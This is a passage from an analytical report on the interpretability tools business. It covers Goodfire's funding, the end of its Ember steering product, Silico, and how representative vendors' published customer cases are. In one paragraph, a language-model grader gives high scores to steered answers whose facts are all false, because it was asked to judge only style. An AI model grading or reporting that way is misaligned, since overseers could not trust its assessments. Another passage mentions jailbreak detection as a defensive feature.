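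It is unclear whether any developer has changed a model because of something on Neuronpedia. A feature page shows what a feature does, but not who looked it up or what they did next. The effects of programming toolkits are just as hard to trace. NNsight, from the National Deep Inference Fabric, lets researchers read and alter activations, and EleutherAI's software labels features automatically. Both run as part of the user's own code, so a model change made with their help becomes public only if the user describes it.

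### Who pays for free tools

Transluce aimed to raise $11 million for the year, about 7% of what Goodfire raised in its February 2026 round. It planned to spend 60% on expanding its research and 15% on testing new models and urgent risks to the public. About a fifth of its funding came from earned revenue, which it hoped to grow into a sustainable business. Its paid work includes a contract with the EU AI Office.

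Nonprofits can still have reasons to please developers. Some developers use Docent, and Transluce's appeal doesn't break down its revenue by source. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its current assessment there, but that arrangement applies to one project. FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, relies on philanthropic funding to protect its independence, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*.

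Transluce also helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document its working conditions at OpenAI. Such rules matter most when an evaluator depends on a developer's permission. The HAL researchers didn't need that permission to announce the leak because they ran the leaderboard themselves. Their money came from philanthropic funders and Princeton, although OpenAI donated credits for running its models.

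### Do free tools change more decisions?

Free tools are ahead of commercial ones on confirmed changes. Princeton's withdrawal of the leaked results is at level 4, while none of Goodfire's cases has passed level 3.

Defenders of paid tools can argue that users who work openly are just easier to observe, and Docent's list of users supports this. Bridgewater, Anthropic and Princeton have all used the free tool, but the documented corrections come from Princeton, which publishes its results and keeps a public record of changes. Bridgewater and some of Goodfire's customers may have made corrections without disclosing them.

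Some changes also take more work than others. Princeton lost the $1,000 it had already spent, but deleting the results from a leaderboard took little work. Prima Mente would have to run laboratory experiments to act on fragment length, and a developer might have to retrain a model. Users of free tools may therefore make more changes because their changes are easier.

The tools also differ in method, not just price. Docent analyzes transcripts, while most of Goodfire's work analyzes activations, so Docent's lead may be due to the method. Silico and Neuronpedia would be a fairer comparison, but people can act on what they learn from either without telling anyone. Transluce could improve the evidence by asking all Docent users what they last changed because of it and publishing how many had changed nothing. Goodfire could ask its customers the same question.

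## Whether there is paying demand, and how representative the published cases are

A company can keep what it learned from an interpretability vendor secret and still pay for more, so spending could be evidence of useful work that never appears in a published case. Most of the money disclosed so far, though, comes from investors.

### Investors' money and customers' money

Goodfire has raised about $207 million in three rounds. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the first round of $7 million in August 2024. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, pitched a product that would help developers debug AI models and spare them "trial-and-error prompt engineering". Menlo Ventures led a $50 million round in April 2025, at a valuation of $200 million according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm. B Capital led a $150 million round in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.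 The Information reported that OpenAI later explored paying more than $5 billion for the company.

Lightspeed, Menlo and South Park Commons invested in all three rounds. Existing investors usually see a company's accounts, so their decision to put in more money is mild evidence that the accounts didn't alarm them. But investors in a research company less than two years old are paying mainly for what it might sell later.

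Investment is also concentrated in one company, Goodfire. Guide Labs raised $9.3 million in its seed round. According to Contrary, by August 2025 Tilde Research had raised $8 million, and Wisent AI, a start-up that builds guardrails from activations, had raised no more than £500,000. Goodfire's valuation therefore reflects investors' confidence in its team at least as much as their view of the market for interpretability.

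Goodfire has not published its revenue, its number of customers or how many of them renewed, even in its three funding announcements. In March 2026 Labenz said on The Cognitive Revolution that the company had landed "a first wave of blue-chip customers", a couple of which had discovered it through his podcast, but he gave no total. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls Prima Mente one of Goodfire's first customers. Private start-ups rarely publish their revenue, so the missing figures are not a sign of poor sales. Transluce has disclosed more about its income, telling donors that it earns about a fifth of its funding.

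The closest thing to a sales figure comes from Contrary's August 2025 profile of Goodfire, which reports that token volume on Ember, Goodfire's product at the time, was "nearly tripling monthly". Without a starting volume, that growth rate doesn't show how much users were paying. If they processed 10 million tokens in the first month at Ember's highest listed price, they would have paid $19. After five months of tripling, they would be paying about $4,600 a month, less than the price of five Silico seats. Contrary also attributes the growth to hundreds of researchers doing fundamental interpretability work, who are not the businesses that investors hope will buy. There is also reason for some caution about the profile, which dates Goodfire's first partnerships to before 2024, although the company was founded in June of that year.

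Vendors and investors often cite surveys as evidence of demand. In the seed announcement, Deng cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence of unintended model behaviour. The survey is good evidence that companies have a problem, but they can respond by rewording a prompt, switching models or tolerating occasional errors. Contrary estimates the market for "explainable AI" at roughly $10 billion in 2025 and $25 billion by 2030. That category includes older tools that don't examine a model's activations, so the forecast is a poor guide to what Goodfire could earn.

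### The rise and end of Ember

Goodfire's first public product was a standalone demonstration, a desktop interface for steering Llama 3 8B that it released in September 2024 and described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. In December it released Ember, a hosted programming interface. A developer's software sent text to Goodfire's computers, which ran one of two Llama models with an SAE attached. The developer could search the SAE's features, see which were active and turn them up or down. A tool called Auto Steer selected the features and their strengths from a short prompt describing the desired behaviour.

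At the launch, Goodfire named three organisations that were already using Ember: Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which tests AI systems for harmful behaviour. It also demonstrated what other customers might build. In one demonstration, Ember strengthened the model's refusal feature when it detected the pattern of a jailbreak. In another, a classifier based on three features, including one for "business expansion", classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy.

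Goodfire was open about Ember's weaknesses. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, which it published the same month, describes an experiment in which researchers asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while steering it to talk like a pirate. At a steering strength of 0.5, the style changed completely. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, but the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong and the model gave measurements in nautical units. At 1.4, every factual claim was false, but the language model grading the answers still gave a high score because Goodfire had asked it to judge only coherence and pirate style. The kitchenware shop could make its chatbot friendlier in this way and not notice that it had started quoting the wrong delivery times.

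The researchers also found that steering and classification needed different SAEs. Steering worked best with a small, very sparse SAE near the middle of the model, while a classifier was likely to need a larger one in an early or late layer. A standard product with one SAE per model was therefore a compromise. Goodfire's public SAE for the smaller Llama model reads layer 19. Rakuten's filter uses the same model but reads layer 12 through its own SAE, so Rakuten, one of Ember's first three named users, ended up with custom work.

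Ember's prices made it hard for Goodfire to build a large business on it. Contrary lists $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger, with a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute per organisation. A customer who ran the larger model continuously at that limit would process 2.16 billion tokens in a 30-day month and pay about $4,100. Goodfire would have needed about 20 such customers to earn $1 million a year, though some customers may have negotiated higher limits. By Labenz's account, a single engagement with embedded researchers can easily bring in $1 million a year. Once Goodfire had released the SAEs, customers with their own hardware could also run them for free instead of paying for Ember.

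Over the next year Goodfire used the name Ember for more and more things. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* describes Ember as a "universal, model-agnostic platform", and a month later the company put the name on a tool for painting pictures with an image model's features. Goodfire also lists Ember as the service it provided to Prima Mente, but the original interface could not have run Prima Mente's DNA model, so Ember there must mean Goodfire's software in general.

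In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its 2024 research posts: "Our SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." It gave no reason. In its funding announcement that month, Goodfire described a "model design environment" that it used for its own research and also took to customers. Silico, which Goodfire introduced in April, also began as an internal tool, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

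Goodfire has not explained why it dropped the interface. The disappointing results of steering are one likely reason, but its staff have also described problems that a hosted Llama model could not solve. Deng and her colleague Mark Bissell, who did forward-deployed engineering for health systems at Palantir, told Latent Space about deployments with multilingual messages, regulated industries and sensitive data that Goodfire's researchers could not see. Scientific customers also want to study their own models, which Ember did not host. Researchers embedded with a client can work around these problems, but each can serve only a few clients at once.

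With Silico, Goodfire is trying to sell some of that expertise without supplying a researcher. The analyst firm Verdantix describes a download for individual researchers on Apple computers and an enterprise version that runs on the customer's own infrastructure, plus some consulting. The enterprise version removes one of Ember's main obstacles, because the customer's model and data can stay where they are. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports that the company passed an independent security audit in May 2026. Large companies often require such an audit before signing a contract. Goodfire is evidently preparing to sell to them, though this doesn't show how many have bought.

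### Weak demand or a search for the right product

Other companies besides Goodfire have changed what they sell. Leap Labs moved from explaining models to finding patterns in scientists' datasets. Tilde Research released Sieve a week before Goodfire released Ember. Contrary reported that by August 2025 Tilde had shifted to building infrastructure that makes interpretability models cheaper to train, but gave no reason for the shift.

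A sceptic would say that these companies offered explanations, found few buyers and moved on. Tilde now uses interpretability mainly to design its own models. Goodfire closed its interface for steering Llama models, which it would have had little reason to do if businesses had been eager to use it.

The other interpretation is that start-ups normally change products several times before they find one that sells. Goodfire's history supports this better than the other companies' histories do, because Goodfire has changed how it delivers its work much more than what it promises. In 2024 it told VentureBeat that it would map a model, show developers which parts were causing trouble and let them perform "surgery". Its 2026 home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, has the headings "Understand", "Debug" and "Design". The price of a typical sale has gone up, from at most a few thousand dollars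 a month for Ember to $1,000 per seat for Silico and sometimes seven figures for an engagement. A company that could not find buyers would more likely have cut its prices.

Demand for steering as a product looks weak. Demand for interpretability findings is harder to judge, because a client who pays $1 million for embedded researchers also gets several skilled machine-learning engineers, who are scarce and expensive. They may fix the client's data pipeline, choose better training settings or add a simple test that nobody had written. The client could be delighted and buy again without having needed any interpretability work. Measuring demand for the findings themselves would require comparing the engagement with an equally expensive team of engineers who never look at activations, and no vendor has published such a comparison.

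Sales of Silico could eventually be more informative, since the customer's own staff do the work. If most clients who finished engagements with Goodfire then bought seats for their own researchers, that would suggest they valued the methods as well as Goodfire's staff. If few did, they probably valued mainly the staff. Goodfire has not published any such figures, and it was still asking customers to request early access on Silico's product page in May 2026.

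High renewal rates are good evidence that customers value a tool, but a vendor whose findings permanently solved its clients' problems could have low ones. A retailer that filters personal data has to keep paying for as long as the filter runs, even if nobody has learned anything about the model, while a client that deletes faulty training data may never need the vendor again.

Some customers might also buy explanations without intending to act on them. Contrary expects regulation to increase demand, because European law requires transparency from high-risk AI systems. A bank might pay for a report on its lending model, file it for the regulator and change nothing. The vendor would record the same revenue as if the bank had found and removed a bias.

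### Which cases become public

Goodfire's home page lists eight results and an essay. The results range from the Alzheimer's biomarkers to a study of models that keep writing out their reasoning after settling on an answer, in which probes saved up to 68% of the tokens. None of the eight is a case where the work failed or a client ignored the result. That is to be expected of advertising, but the same people also decide which customer stories and research posts to publish.

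Names and logos are weaker evidence than case studies. Silico's product page has a heading that reads "We've helped design AI for", but a vendor could truthfully put a company's logo under such a heading after a finished pilot, an unpaid collaboration or a cancelled subscription. One of Ember's three launch users, Rakuten, became a detailed public case. Contrary mentions benefits for the early partners as a group, such as "higher safety-benchmark scores" and "new scientific insights", but gives no figures and doesn't specify which partners got which benefits.

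Goodfire's April 2025 funding announcement quotes a client directly. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, said that Goodfire's tools had helped Arc extract "novel biological concepts that are accelerating our scientific discovery process". The published research on Evo 2 doesn't support a claim this strong. Hsu named no experiment that Arc ran, dropped or redesigned as a result, so outsiders can't check his claim.

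Confidentiality can hide successes as well as failures. A developer that removes an embarrassing fault may not want anyone to know the fault was there, and a company that gains an advantage over its rivals has no reason to explain how. But scientific partners want to publish, which may be why Goodfire's best-documented client work is so often in biology.

A few published cases are weak evidence about the rest. In a hypothetical example, a vendor has completed 20 pilots and published 3. In all 3, the client changed its model because of a finding. But the vendor never publishes pilots that led to no change, and some clients that did make changes refuse permission to publish.

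| Pilots that led to a change | Share of those that the vendor published | Published successes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 (15%) | 100% | 3 |
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 50% | 3 |
| 12 of 20 (60%) | 25% | 3 |
| 20 of 20 (100%) | 15% | 3 |

A buyer who reads about the three published pilots cannot tell which row is true. If the first row is true, a new customer has roughly a one in seven chance of getting a finding worth acting on, while if the last is true, the customer is practically certain to get one. More detail about the three pilots would not help, because the uncertainty is about the other 17.

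No Goodfire client has publicly confirmed making a change because of a finding, so Goodfire's record is less favourable than that of the vendor in this example. If none of the vendor's three published pilots had led to a change, the number of all 20 pilots that had led to one could still be anything from 0 to 17, but low numbers would become more likely. If 10 of the 20 pilots had led to changes and the vendor had picked three to publish at random, there would be an 11% chance that none of the three had led to a change. If 2 of the 20 had, the chance would be 72%.

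Vendors choose which cases to publish, and one with a confirmed change would want to publish it first, so the absence of such cases is informative. But clients who have made changes may be the least willing to talk about them. Since it is hard to know which effect is larger, the absence is some evidence that confirmed changes are uncommon, but not strong evidence. An outsider who could question the clients of five randomly chosen pilots would learn much more. If half of the 20 pilots had led to changes, the chance of finding none among those five would be below 2%.

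Customers are also selected before a pilot begins. Goodfire says it engages "deeply and selectively" with teams building high-stakes or frontier systems. Such teams have difficult models, good data and staff who can act on what they learn. Even if all of them had changed their models, the kitchenware shop could not expect the same result, and Goodfire might well decline to work with it.

### What a buyer could disclose

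Buyers could remove much of this uncertainty without revealing their data, their model's weights or the price they paid. The most useful facts would fit in a short statement:

- whether the buyer paid, and whether it bought again
- what it changed because of a finding, or that it changed nothing
- what it had already tried, and what that had found
- whether any tool it adopted is still running, with the date of the statement

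The kitchenware shop could write that it paid for a three-month engagement, deleted 212 support tickets that its own search had missed, and did not renew because the leaks had stopped. Readers would then know that the case had reached level 5 and that the lack of renewal was a sign of success.

Some buyers could not publish even that much, because admitting to a leak might invite a lawsuit, but they could let the vendor count them anonymously. The vendor could report, for instance, that of 20 pilots it completed in a year, 7 led to a change, 9 did not, and the clients in the other 4 did not answer. The share of pilots that led to a change would then be between 35% and 55%, a far narrower range than the three success stories allow. An auditor could check the count against the contracts, much as one has already checked Goodfire's security.
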